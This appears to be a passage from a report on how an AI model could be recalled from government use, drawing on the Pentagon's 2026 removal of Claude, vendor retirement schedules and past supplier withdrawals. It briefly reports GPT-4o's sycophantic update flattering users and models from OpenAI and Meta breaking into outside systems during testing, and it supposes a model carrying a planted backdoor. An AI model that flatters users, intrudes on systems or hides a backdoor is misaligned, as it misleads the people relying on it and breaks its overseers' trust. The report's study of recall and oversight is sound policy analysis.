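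On October 5, the BBC reported that the Department had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a summary on a Korean news site, puts the delay at about two months past a target of the end of August and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. The two-month figure must be loose, since October 5 was only five weeks after the end of August. If the BBC was right, use had ended by October 5. If the Department kept to Michael's schedule, use had ended by September 30, or day 215.

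### What the 90% figure counted

Michael's figure was a spoken estimate. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) described it as 90% of the classified AI workload, so it left out unclassified systems and the computers on which contractors used Claude for defence work.

The share of workload moved can also differ greatly from the share of systems moved. Suppose 50 classified systems used Claude, and one made 80% of the requests while the other 49 split the rest equally. The Department could reach about 90% by moving that one and 24 of the others. That would leave 25 systems, each of which might need its own tests and security approval. Michael did not say how he measured the 90%, so nobody can work out from it how many systems still used Claude on September 10.

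### When Claude left Maven

Palantir's Maven system, which helps the military choose targets, depended on Claude to sort and analyse information for its users. Developers had also built some of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for a March story carried by Air Force Times. One of them said that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Palantir had a strong reason to get this right, because its Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion.

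Palantir probably rebuilt only one layer of the product. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of the Department's existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. It could not issue a command to a weapon. If that description fits Maven, Palantir could keep the maps and data feeds and change only the parts that sent work to Claude and used its answers.

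Accounts differ on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude in Maven. Michael said on September 10 that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said Claude remained in Maven until about the end of September.

Other reports help to date the move but do not settle the disagreement. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reported that Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps said on March 20 that the Corps would not use Claude as part of Maven. Smith was describing one service's decision, so his statement does not date the change for everyone else. On June 8, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. If Michael was right, most of the Maven work seems most likely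 to have moved in June or early July.

Both accounts could be true. Most Maven users may have switched to a new model by midsummer while a few commands or old workflows still sent requests to Claude in September. Michael spoke on the record and was in a position to know, but he had also led the dispute with Anthropic, was awaiting the appeals court's decision, and had an interest in showing that the Department could manage without the company. The BBC's later date is the safer measure of removal time, which runs until the last use.

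### Where removal was quick

Officials could remove Claude fastest where staff used it through one shared service. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration announced that it was removing Anthropic from its USAi platform and from the Multiple Award Schedule, a list of suppliers with terms agreed in advance. Its administrator, Edward Forst, said the decision supported the president's national-security policy.

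GSA reversed itself on April 3, 35 days later, because of Judge Lin's injunction. It said it was restoring Anthropic's technology to its status before February 27 (GSA, 2026). It would keep letting other software connect to Anthropic's products and would offer Claude in GSA Chat, its own chatbot. Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that by April 6, federal workers who had lost access to Claude for Government were receiving notices that they could log in again.

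Civilian agencies could therefore keep using Claude while the military was removing it. In mid-September, Anthropic extended its $1-per-user offer of Claude for Government until October 31 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

Some small defence companies also acted within days, without waiting for a detailed instruction from the Department. Harstrick, of the investment firm J2 Ventures, said that ten of its companies had backed away from Claude and were replacing it, Capital Brief reported in the week after the order. Most of them worked on large defence contracts and interpreted the requirements strictly. Reuters reported that Lockheed Martin and other large contractors were also expected to remove Anthropic's technology.

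### Why the military took longer

In early March, Claude was the only model deployed on the Department's classified networks, according to CBS News. OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models to those networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, but the Department still had to install, test and approve them. On March 17 its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use for operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Michael later called the Department's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

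The war with Iran gave commanders a strong reason not to switch Claude off early. Reuters' sources said the military was still using it in the war after the blacklisting, when the Department was describing it as a risk to its own forces. A person who described Claude's military uses to CBS News said its main task was to sort through large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise the results. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days. Staff working by hand could hardly have kept up that pace.

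Custom agents and workflows also made Claude harder to remove. Pentagon developers had built agents that searched vast amounts of data, and they would lose these agents by moving to another company's model. One Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. Each workflow built in March added to the work of removing Claude by the September deadline.

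Many staff also thought Claude was the best model available and hoped to keep it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving completely to another developer and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. Planning for a possible return was sensible while two lawsuits were undecided, because a judge could have made agencies reverse work they had just done. But it also gave people a reason to leave prompts, connections and old settings in place.

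#### Certificates from contractors

General Atomics, which makes military drones, told its suppliers in April to review the Department's memo and their own orders, and warned that it might ask them to confirm compliance. Its *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) still described Anthropic's products as an "unacceptable supply chain risk", a phrase Davies had dropped from her second memo. Suppliers who read both documents could reasonably have wondered which memo applied.

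Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, reports that by July offices within one agency were sending requests for confirmation with different wording, deadlines and definitions of what counted as use. Some offices asked companies to tick one of two boxes, and at least one form was so badly worded that a company could arguably have ticked either. Others sent long questionnaires about subcontractors, finished products and future plans, some of which ended with a certification citing the law against false statements to the government.

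Prime contractors then added their own versions. Some asked subcontractors either to certify, after a full audit of their own systems and suppliers, that they had found no Anthropic products, or to report the use they had found and commit to ending it by a fixed date. A subcontractor with several customers might receive several different forms in a week. Some requests went further than the contract allowed, and some contracts did not contain the relevant supply-chain clause.

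Mayer Brown advised companies to certify only what they had checked and to record any extra cost or delay, since the government might owe them compensation. This was good advice for the companies, but it made their certificates harder to combine. If one supplier searched only the computers it used for a defence contract and another searched its whole business, their certificates of "no use" would mean different things. The Department would have needed every supplier to answer the same questions and use the same search method to know how much of its supply chain was free of Claude.

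The research laboratory also relied on its contractors' own reports. These are evidence that the contractors looked for Claude, but weaker evidence that they found every use, because it could be inside software they had bought.

### How the work continued without Claude

Some of Claude's work went back to people. An official told Reuters in March that staff were searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers lost Claude Code, which had been widely used in the Pentagon. Another senior official sympathised with them but thought they should not have depended on one tool. These accounts come from the first weeks, when few replacements were available, and nobody published a measurement of how much the work slowed.

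Opinions of the replacements varied. A contractor told Reuters in March that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. The models may have improved in those six months, and the users may have been comparing them with an old version of Claude. Neither speaker offered test results, and Michael was defending the change while the contractor was explaining why people resented it.

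Unclassified work followed a different timetable. The Department's GenAI.mil platform already offered Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the platform added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 185 days after the order. The addition had long been expected, but it is little evidence of when Maven changed models, because Maven's classified work ran separately.

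One official told DefenseScoop that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. Those limits came from the platform, so replacing Claude with an equally capable model would not have removed them.

### Forecasts and the outcome

In March, people who knew the Department's systems disagreed widely about how long removal would take. A source close to Palantir said swapping one model for another was simple. A contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems for military use could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. The following comparison of the official deadlines and outside estimates with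 the result assumes that use had ended by October 5, as the BBC reported.

| Deadline or estimate | Expected time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's order of February 27 | August 27, day 181 | Missed by about five weeks |
| Davies's first memo | September 2, day 187 | Missed by four to five weeks |
| Davies's second memo | September 29, day 214 | Met, or missed by less than a week |
| Stanley, on Iran operations | More than a month before the move could start | Plausible, as classified testing was still under way in June |
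| Reuters' contractor, on recertification | Months | Consistent with a total of about seven months |
| Saunders, on certification | 12 to 18 months | Longer than the whole removal |
| Michael, on the final 10% | End of September, about day 215 | Probably met |

The Department roughly met its last deadline, after extending the original by a month. Part of the delay had little to do with the technology. If the research laboratory had notified its contractors a week after the second memo, they would have had three more months to search their systems. Earlier notice would not have shortened the testing of replacements on classified networks, but the search and the testing could have gone on at the same time.

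Saunders was probably too pessimistic about Claude because he was describing the certification of a complete new system, whereas Palantir could keep Maven and change the model inside it. Hegseth had also ordered faster approvals in January, before the dispute ended in Claude's exclusion. Some offices may have finished on time by giving up a task or returning it to staff. An office that went back to Excel had fully removed Claude without replacing it with another model.

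The seven months covered writing the orders, testing substitutes and rebuilding workflows as well as installing a new model, which may have been as simple as the source close to Palantir said.

### How far the case applies to a recall

The removal happened under conditions that a developer could not count on in a recall. The Department's leaders wanted Claude removed and had the authority to order it. Three rival developers had already won contracts with the Department. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition while it fought the designation in court. The case therefore gives no direct evidence about what would happen if Anthropic wanted to withdraw a model and the Department wanted to keep it.

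The reason for removal also affected its speed. The Department objected to Anthropic's terms and feared what the company might do, but it had not found a fault in the copies it was running, so commanders could keep using them during a war while they prepared replacements. If the Department had found a planted backdoor, seven more months of use would have been much harder to defend. It could have cut access first and accepted slower work, as civilian agencies did in February and March, although those agencies did not rely on Claude to process a thousand targets a day. Seven months is therefore a poor estimate of how quickly the Department could stop a dangerous model, though it is better evidence of how long an orderly replacement takes when the old model stays available.

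Although the defence secretary backed the order, some staff delayed, hoping it would be cancelled. An official told Reuters that others were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". A developer asking the same people to give up a model they liked could not threaten their careers, so it would have to persuade them or their superiors that the fault was serious.

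## What happens when the supplier ends the service

The Defense Department chose to stop using Claude, whereas in a recall the supplier would make that decision. Suppliers have ended services before, mostly through routine retirements of old models, but sometimes because they found a fault or objected to what a government was doing with their product.

### Ordinary retirement

Developers retire old models mainly to free computers for new models, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains. After the end date, software that requests the old model gets an error. The length of notice depends on the developer and on the cloud through which the customer reaches the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through Amazon Bedrock, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets the rules for that service.

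| Supplier | Usual notice | Example | Government regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised and image models; sometimes 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5 ends December 11, 2026 | No separate schedule |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5 ends January 22, 2027 | Amazon and Google set their own dates on the clouds they run |
| Microsoft (Azure) | End date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead; reminder 60 days before | GPT-5 ends February 6, 2027, by the June 2026 schedule | Separate schedule, with reminders 60 and 30 days before |
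| AWS (Bedrock) | 6 months for most new models, 45 days for the rest | Claude Sonnet 4.5 ends April 8, 2027 | Dates listed by region; Claude 3 Haiku ended on September 10, 2026 |
| Google Cloud | End date usually set at release, often a year ahead | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image ends March 15, 2027 | One date per model, with no separate government list |

Anthropic has shortened the notice it gives before retiring a model, from six months for Claude 2 in January 2025 to 60–62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025.

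Companies have sometimes given less notice than they promised. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would end on January 14, 2027, three months later, although it promises six months' notice for generally available models. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched before September 2026, promises at least six months' notice. Yet AWS gave customers in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore 34 days' notice for Claude 3 Haiku.

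More often, companies have extended a deadline. In April 2026, Google Cloud moved the end of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite to October 16, according to its *Vertex AI release notes*. Customers gained nearly four months with the first two and nearly three with Flash-Lite. In September, Google Cloud gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image more than five extra months, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Microsoft had told a customer that a preview of the video model Sora 2 would end on June 2, according to Alex (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry Sora 2 retirement date feels too early*, but it later listed July 15. Published dates therefore show five extensions in 2026. By contrast, 13 models that AWS's *Model lifecycle* listed in May all ended on the dates it gave then.

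A firm retirement date can be hard to find. A customer who posted the question *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* on Google's developer forum had found an October 2026 date for the model on Google's business platform but no date on its developer service.

Customers can often keep using a model after its developer's own end date. Anthropic stopped serving Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, but Amazon Bedrock customers can use it for another four months. The gap can be longer for government customers. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 28, 2025, and AWS planned to keep it in GovCloud, its region for US government customers, until July 30, 2026, nine months later. The extra time is convenient when a model is merely old, but if Anthropic were recalling the model because of a planted backdoor, it would have to get AWS to bring that date forward.

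Some customers can keep a model even longer. AWS lets customers arrange privately with the developer to keep access after the end date, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated computing capacity for the same purpose. A developer planning a recall would need to check its private arrangements as well as its public service.

#### Government regions

Microsoft schedules models to retire from Azure Government, its cloud for US government customers, on the same date as from its commercial cloud. It aims to make the replacement available in Azure Government about 30 days before the old model retires, and postpones the retirement if the overlap would be shorter. Agencies can test the replacement in the commercial cloud about 90 days ahead, but they may not be allowed to use sensitive data there.

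Thirty days is a short time for testing. An office that handles 20 reports a day could run about 440 of them through both models in 22 working days. If the new model makes a serious new mistake in 0.5% of cases, the office has an 11% chance of seeing no such mistake.

Government customers also have fewer models to choose from. In May 2026, Microsoft's government schedule listed only five language models, compared with dozens in the commercial cloud. When Microsoft retired a May 2024 version of GPT-4o in March, it moved many commercial customers to GPT-5.1 but government customers to the older GPT-4.1. Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 as available in the government cloud until October 2027, a year longer than in the commercial cloud. An agency might welcome the extra year, but a fault found in GPT-4.1 in 2027 could affect the government after most companies had moved to other models.

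Microsoft says that its government clouds typically offer only one version of a model at a time, apart from a 30-day overlap. If a fault appeared two months after an upgrade, an agency probably could not go back to the earlier version unless Microsoft reinstalled it.

Canada has had a similar shortage. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer with a family-wellness app explained that its data had to stay in Canada, where Google offered no replacement. Google said in its notice that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached its Canadian region on November 9.

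An agency that keeps an old model as a fallback could also lose access to it without noticing. Once a Bedrock model is due for retirement, AWS may cut off a customer that has not used it for 15 days.

#### Faster retirement for safety

Some suppliers have reserved the right to withdraw a model with less notice for safety, security or compliance reasons. OpenAI's notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Microsoft can order an emergency retirement if it finds a security or compliance problem. AWS applies OpenAI's terms, including the safety exception, to GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice includes no stated exception, although its contracts may contain one.

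The published schedules do not attribute any retirement to a dangerous fault, so they do not show how these exceptions would work in practice. But they show that a cloud company can change a customer's model quickly. Microsoft automatically upgrades many customers when a version retires. Customers with reserved computing capacity must start the move themselves, and Azure can then transfer their traffic in 20 to 30 minutes without interrupting the service. Most of a 60-day notice period is for customers to test and adapt their own software.

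### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI removed an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

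OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday its staff had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Free users got the old version back first, according to a message from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

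OpenAI therefore took about two days to remove the version, on servers it controlled and with a working earlier version ready. Making that replacement for hundreds of millions of people took much longer than OpenAI's 35-second halt on its research infrastructure.

OpenAI's update had scored well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but the company had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it. It has since said this was the wrong decision. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

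OpenAI monitored feedback and other signals from its own service and found within two days that its model was agreeing with users too readily. Anthropic gets no such signals from Claude Gov, so the same fault could last for months there, and military analysts might not complain about it.

### Why users wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI had more trouble when it tried to remove GPT-4o altogether. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, including some who had become attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

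In late January 2026, OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It reported that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. OpenAI removed the model on that date, after earlier protests had delayed the removal by 190 days.

Part of what people liked about GPT-4o may have been a fault. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that people resisted the model's retirement because it had become so good at pleasing them. The critic regarded the campaign to save it as evidence that it was unsafe. If the critic is right, a developer can't take users' enthusiasm as a sign that a model is sound. The Pentagon staff who delayed replacing Claude because they preferred it knew of no such fault, and nor did anyone else, but they would probably have been just as reluctant if Claude had a hidden one.

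GPT-4o remained available outside ChatGPT after February. Software developers can use two dated versions through OpenAI's own service until January 14, 2027. Microsoft will run customers' fine-tuned versions until October 1, 2027, almost 20 months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. Microsoft has also let existing customers keep training new ones, according to a post on its blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Fine-tuning may not remove a fault in the original model, so a recall would have to include the fine-tuned versions too.

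Embedding models stay available even longer. In April 2024, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* said that the model text-embedding-ada-002 would retire no earlier than April 2025. The date is now April 2027. If Microsoft retired the model, customers would have to rebuild their search indexes, which gives Microsoft a good reason to keep it available.

### Google leaves Project Maven

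Google's decision to leave Project Maven in 2018 shows what can happen when a supplier objects to military work. The Defense Department had started Maven in 2017 to use machine learning to find people and objects in drone video. Google supplied AI software as a subcontractor to the technology company ECS Federal. Gizmodo disclosed Google's role in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees then signed a letter asking the company to leave, and some resigned.

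On June 1, Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that the company would not seek another contract when the current one ended in March 2019. The Department had about nine months' notice, and Google kept working during that time. Google avoided breaking a supplier's duty to keep performing by letting the contract run out. It did not have to switch anything off, so the case provides little evidence about whether it could have.

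The drone-video work continued after Google stopped supplying specialised AI for it. In March 2019 the Intercept reported that another company would take over the work and still use Google's ordinary cloud computing for some of it. Palantir later became Maven's best-known contractor, and the project grew into the targeting system from which the Pentagon removed Claude in 2026. Maven has therefore twice kept running after losing an important AI supplier.

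Google's refusal didn't last either. A week after Greene's announcement, the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. It won a Pentagon AI contract that July, and its Gemini models now run on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform.

Google's departure from Maven may still have had some effect. The Department had to find other engineers and transfer the work, and Google's employees no longer had to contribute to a project they opposed. But no one has publicly measured how much the change delayed Maven, and any delay was clearly temporary.

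### Amazon's halt on police face recognition

Amazon could act faster because it ran Rekognition, its image-analysis service, on its own cloud. On June 10, 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it announced a one-year halt on police use of the service's face recognition. It gave no advance notice. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the best-known users, said it would stop using the tool. In May 2021, Amazon extended the halt until further notice.

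Amazon's original announcement was only a few sentences long and did not define "police". Amazon exempted organisations that look for missing children and victims of human trafficking, but did not say whether the halt covered federal agencies such as the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

In January 2024, FedScoop reported that the Justice Department's AI inventory included an FBI project using Amazon's Rekognition. The FBI wanted to search images and video for items such as weapons and explosives. Amazon replied that its halt on police use applied to police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and that nothing in the inventory showed a violation. Rekognition can identify objects as well as faces, so the FBI could use it without face recognition, but the inventory did not show whether it was doing so.

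Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, told the American television programme Frontline in early 2020 that he didn't think Amazon knew how many police departments were using its face recognition. Police could combine Rekognition with other AWS services in their own software. A company can close the accounts it recognises as belonging to police, but it may miss an agency that buys through a contractor.

Police continued to use face recognition from other suppliers. IBM and Microsoft announced restrictions in the same week as Amazon, but specialist companies such as Clearview AI kept selling to police.

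Recalling a faulty version would avoid much of the argument over definitions. Amazon had to decide which customers counted as police and which uses counted as face recognition, but a developer that finds a backdoor in one version can tell every customer to stop using it for any purpose.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call jointly reported on a surveillance system run by Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit. They said the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

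Microsoft opened a review on August 15. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud-storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. The announcement came 41 days after the review began and 50 days after the report. Microsoft spent most of that time investigating and deciding, since it controlled the data centres and could disable an account quickly. It continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

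Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the unit's stored files. An earlier review, which it described in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company changed course only after journalists published new information. Even a supplier that owns the computers may therefore know little about what a government does on them, especially if it has promised not to read the government's data.

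The unit may have moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. The Guardian reported that the unit took them out of the Dutch data centre in early August, within days of the first report, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If those unnamed sources were right, the unit had enough time during Microsoft's investigation to save the data and continue the surveillance elsewhere.

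If Microsoft had acted earlier, it might have interrupted the surveillance, but it would also have cut off a government customer before checking the accusation. Microsoft could have frozen the data while it investigated. That would have been a drastic step against a military customer, and a mistake could have damaged legitimate work.

### When a new supplier defeats the purpose

Google, Amazon and Microsoft could each stop contributing to a government activity they objected to, but they couldn't make the government stop it. How much that limit matters depends on why the supplier withdrew.

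If a supplier withdraws its model to prevent a harmful use, another supplier can defeat the purpose by replacing it. People whose calls an intelligence unit records are no safer when the recordings move to another company's servers. A refusal can still delay the work, raise its cost or draw public attention to it. It can stop the work completely if nobody else has a good enough product, but that is hard to arrange. After the 2020 restrictions on face recognition, a few smaller companies were enough to keep police supplied. The government may also switch to a less accurate product, which could cause more wrongful arrests or mistaken strikes.

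A developer that withdraws a model because of a fault usually wants the customer to find another supplier. An agency that moves its work from a model with a planted backdoor to a competitor's sound one has removed the danger, even though the work continues. The more easily a government can change suppliers, the more practical a recall becomes, and the less a supplier can achieve by refusing to take part in the government's work.

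A new supplier doesn't help if it provides the same faulty model. An agency could lose access to a Claude version on Anthropic's own service and then get the same version through Amazon Bedrock, or replace GPT-4o with a product that another company had fine-tuned from it. The developer would have to tell every reseller and integrator which weights are faulty, and the agency would have to ask its new supplier which model its product uses.

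Models from different developers can also share a weakness. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. The circumstances differed, but an agency that dropped one company's model over such behaviour would still need to test a rival's model for the same fault before giving it access to the same tools.

Misuse of a dangerous capability is harder to classify. If only one model can find serious security holes in well-defended systems, its developer can prevent much harm by cutting off an abuser. Once a competitor offers the same ability with weaker safeguards, the abuser can switch to the competitor's model. Cutting off the abuser might then delay the harm by only a few months, although defenders could use that time to repair the holes.

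## What the defence record shows about replacing obsolete technology

Weapons usually stay in service much longer than their parts and software are sold or supported. A manufacturer may stop selling a processor after five years, while the aircraft that contains it flies for forty. The US military has therefore spent decades replacing parts and software that suppliers stopped making or supporting, and it has recorded the cost and time involved. Most of those records concern parts that work well but have become hard to buy. A recalled AI model presents the opposite problem, because it is faulty but anyone with a copy can keep running it.

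### How the Department prepares to lose a supplier

The main policy is the Department of Defense's *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages Management* (Instruction 4245.15, 2020). It covers the loss, or expected loss, of a supplier of items, raw materials or software, so a developer retiring an AI model would fit the definition. Each programme office, the team responsible for a weapon or system, must plan and budget for such losses.

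The office must also write certain terms into its contracts, including access to technical data rights and an exit strategy for handing the work to a different contractor. Technical data rights are rights to the drawings, specifications and software needed to build or maintain a system. When one part of the Department learns of a lost supplier, it has 10 business days to tell the others.

The Department of Defense's *Management of Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages* (2022), a manual that accompanies the policy, divides the work into five steps. The office prepares a plan and a team, identifies items at risk, assesses whether and when each loss will matter, compares possible responses and carries one out. Staff identify items at risk by keeping a list of the system's parts and their makers and checking it against discontinuation notices, supplier surveys and forecasting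 tools. An agency that kept a similar list of model versions would know on the first day of a recall which systems to check.

The Defense Standardization Program Office's *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages (DMSMS)* (2016), an edition of the Department's guidebook SD-22, distinguishes between losing support for software and losing the licence to use it. A loss of support may need no response if the software is stable, because it may keep working until the whole system retires. A lost licence needs immediate attention, and so does a security problem, because the office using the software then needs a waiver to continue.

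When a developer stops serving a model from its own computers, the effect is like losing a software licence. If an agency has a copy on an isolated network, the situation is closer to running software that is no longer supported, and an agency applying the usual obsolescence rules might see no reason to hurry to replace it.

### The options and what they cost

SD-22 lists the possible responses roughly in order of difficulty. Mandelbaum and Patterson (2022), of the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, updated the guidebook's average costs in *New DMSMS Resolutions*. The costs below are their figures, in 2022 dollars per obsolete item. The times come from the Department's manual, which averages 39,535 cases.

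| Option | What the office does | Average cost | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved item | Buys another item that the design already allows | $1,179 | 179 |
| Last purchase | Buys enough stock for the system's remaining need | $5,999, plus the stock | 187 |
| Simple substitute | Uses an existing item that meets every requirement | $14,418 | 136 |
| Complex substitute | Tests and uses an existing item with different specifications | $29,126 | 225 |
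| Extended production or support | Pays the supplier to continue | $29,197 | 440 |
| Repair or reclamation | Repairs old items or salvages them from other equipment | $74,524 | 265 |
| New source | Gets another company to make the same item | $301,967 | 190 |
| Design refresh | Develops a new item from existing technical data | $879,821 | 190 |
| Redesign of the surrounding assembly | Changes the unit that contains the item | $1,252,706 | 301 |
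| Redevelopment | Develops a new item without the technical data | $1,915,676 | 190 |
| Complex redesign | Changes several assemblies or replaces the system | $11,792,758 | 644 |

#### Existing substitutes

A simple substitute in software might be a supported version of the same operating system that meets all current requirements. If the replacement does not meet every specification, SD-22 classes it as a complex substitute and calls for thorough testing. A new version of a language model could fall into either class, and an agency cannot tell which until it looks for cases that only the old version got right.

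#### A last purchase

When a supplier announces that it will stop making a part, an office can buy enough to last until the system is retired or changed. For software, it can buy licences and support for the same period. Some vendors also let a customer buy licences for the newest version and apply them to an older one.

The guidebook gives several reasons why stockpiling parts is harder than it looks. Federal law requires a waiver to hold more than two years of operating stock. The government usually cannot require a contractor to buy stock beyond the end of its contract. Nobody can accurately predict how many parts will fail or when the system will be retired.

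An agency that holds a model's weights avoids all this, since a single copy never runs out, even if the model is faulty.

#### Paid extended support

The office can pay the original supplier to continue or hire another company to support the product. The $29,197 average mainly covers setting up the arrangement, and the support itself can cost millions. These cases also took 440 days to close, longer than a typical redesign of the surrounding assembly. The manual does not explain why, but an office whose supplier is still delivering has little reason to close a case quickly.

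#### A new source

Another company can make the same part if the government has the original technical data or can buy it. Without the data, engineers have to copy the part by studying it or design a different one. That costs more than six times as much as setting up a new source, according to Mandelbaum and Patterson's preliminary averages.

No second company can produce Claude or GPT from a set of drawings, so a rival's model counts as a substitute.

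#### Redesign

A small change can force a larger one. SD-22 gives the example of a circuit board that runs an operating system so old that the Department forbids using it. The new operating system will not run on the old board, so the office replaces the board and modifies some of the other software. If several assemblies have to change, the work falls into the most expensive class, which averages $11.8 million and 644 days.

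Offices often combine these options. For example, an office with six months of stock can make a last purchase to cover the gap if a new source needs at least a year. A recall rules that out because the old item is dangerous, so the agency needs another fallback while it prepares the permanent replacement.

### How reliable the averages are

The cost figures come largely from a 2014 survey. Defense Standardization Program Office (2015) reported that 28 organisations gave usable answers covering 4,562 cases. About a third of the cases ended with an item that the design already allowed, and only 44 needed a complex redesign. The average cost of those 44 had a 95% confidence interval of $7.1 million to $13.4 million in the survey's original figures. According to the 2016 guidebook, no data showed whether software cases cost the same as hardware cases. Pethel and Kobren (2026), in *What's New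 at DAU*, reported that a January 2026 update made two limited changes, neither of them to the costs.

The times are not fully comparable, because some offices closed a case when they approved a solution and others waited until they had updated every manual. Staff might also sensibly leave a case open if the shortage was five years away. Simple substitutes took less time on average than approved items, even though they require more work, so the figures must partly reflect urgency. The identical 190-day averages for a new source, a design refresh and redevelopment probably come from a single older category that the guidebook has since divided.

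Claude's removal from the Defense Department took about 220 days, close to the 225-day average for a complex substitute. The match is partly coincidence, since the first figure covers a whole department and the second a single item. But both suggest that bringing an existing substitute into use can take months. Even the shortest average in the manual, 136 days, is more than twice the 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives before retiring a model.

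### Windows XP after its end date

Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows XP on April 8, 2014. The U.S. Navy still ran it on many computers and paid Microsoft for security fixes. That September, in the Navy's *Windows XP Eradication Efforts* (2014), Vice Admiral Ted Branch gave offices on shore until April 30, 2015, to move to Windows 7 or risk disconnection from Navy networks. He expected ships to need longer.

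The Navy was still paying for Windows XP support after that deadline. *Why the U.S. Navy is still paying Microsoft millions for Windows XP* (Hackett, 2015) reports that it signed a $9.1 million contract in June 2015 covering as many as 100,000 machines. That is about $91 a machine, although the price also included support for old versions of Office and Microsoft's server software. Defense One's *Navy forks over $9.1 million for XP support* (2015) says the contract would end on July 12, 2016, with options to extend support to June 2017 and raise the total to $30.8 million. The final 11 months would therefore have cost $21.7 million, more than twice the price of the first 13 months.

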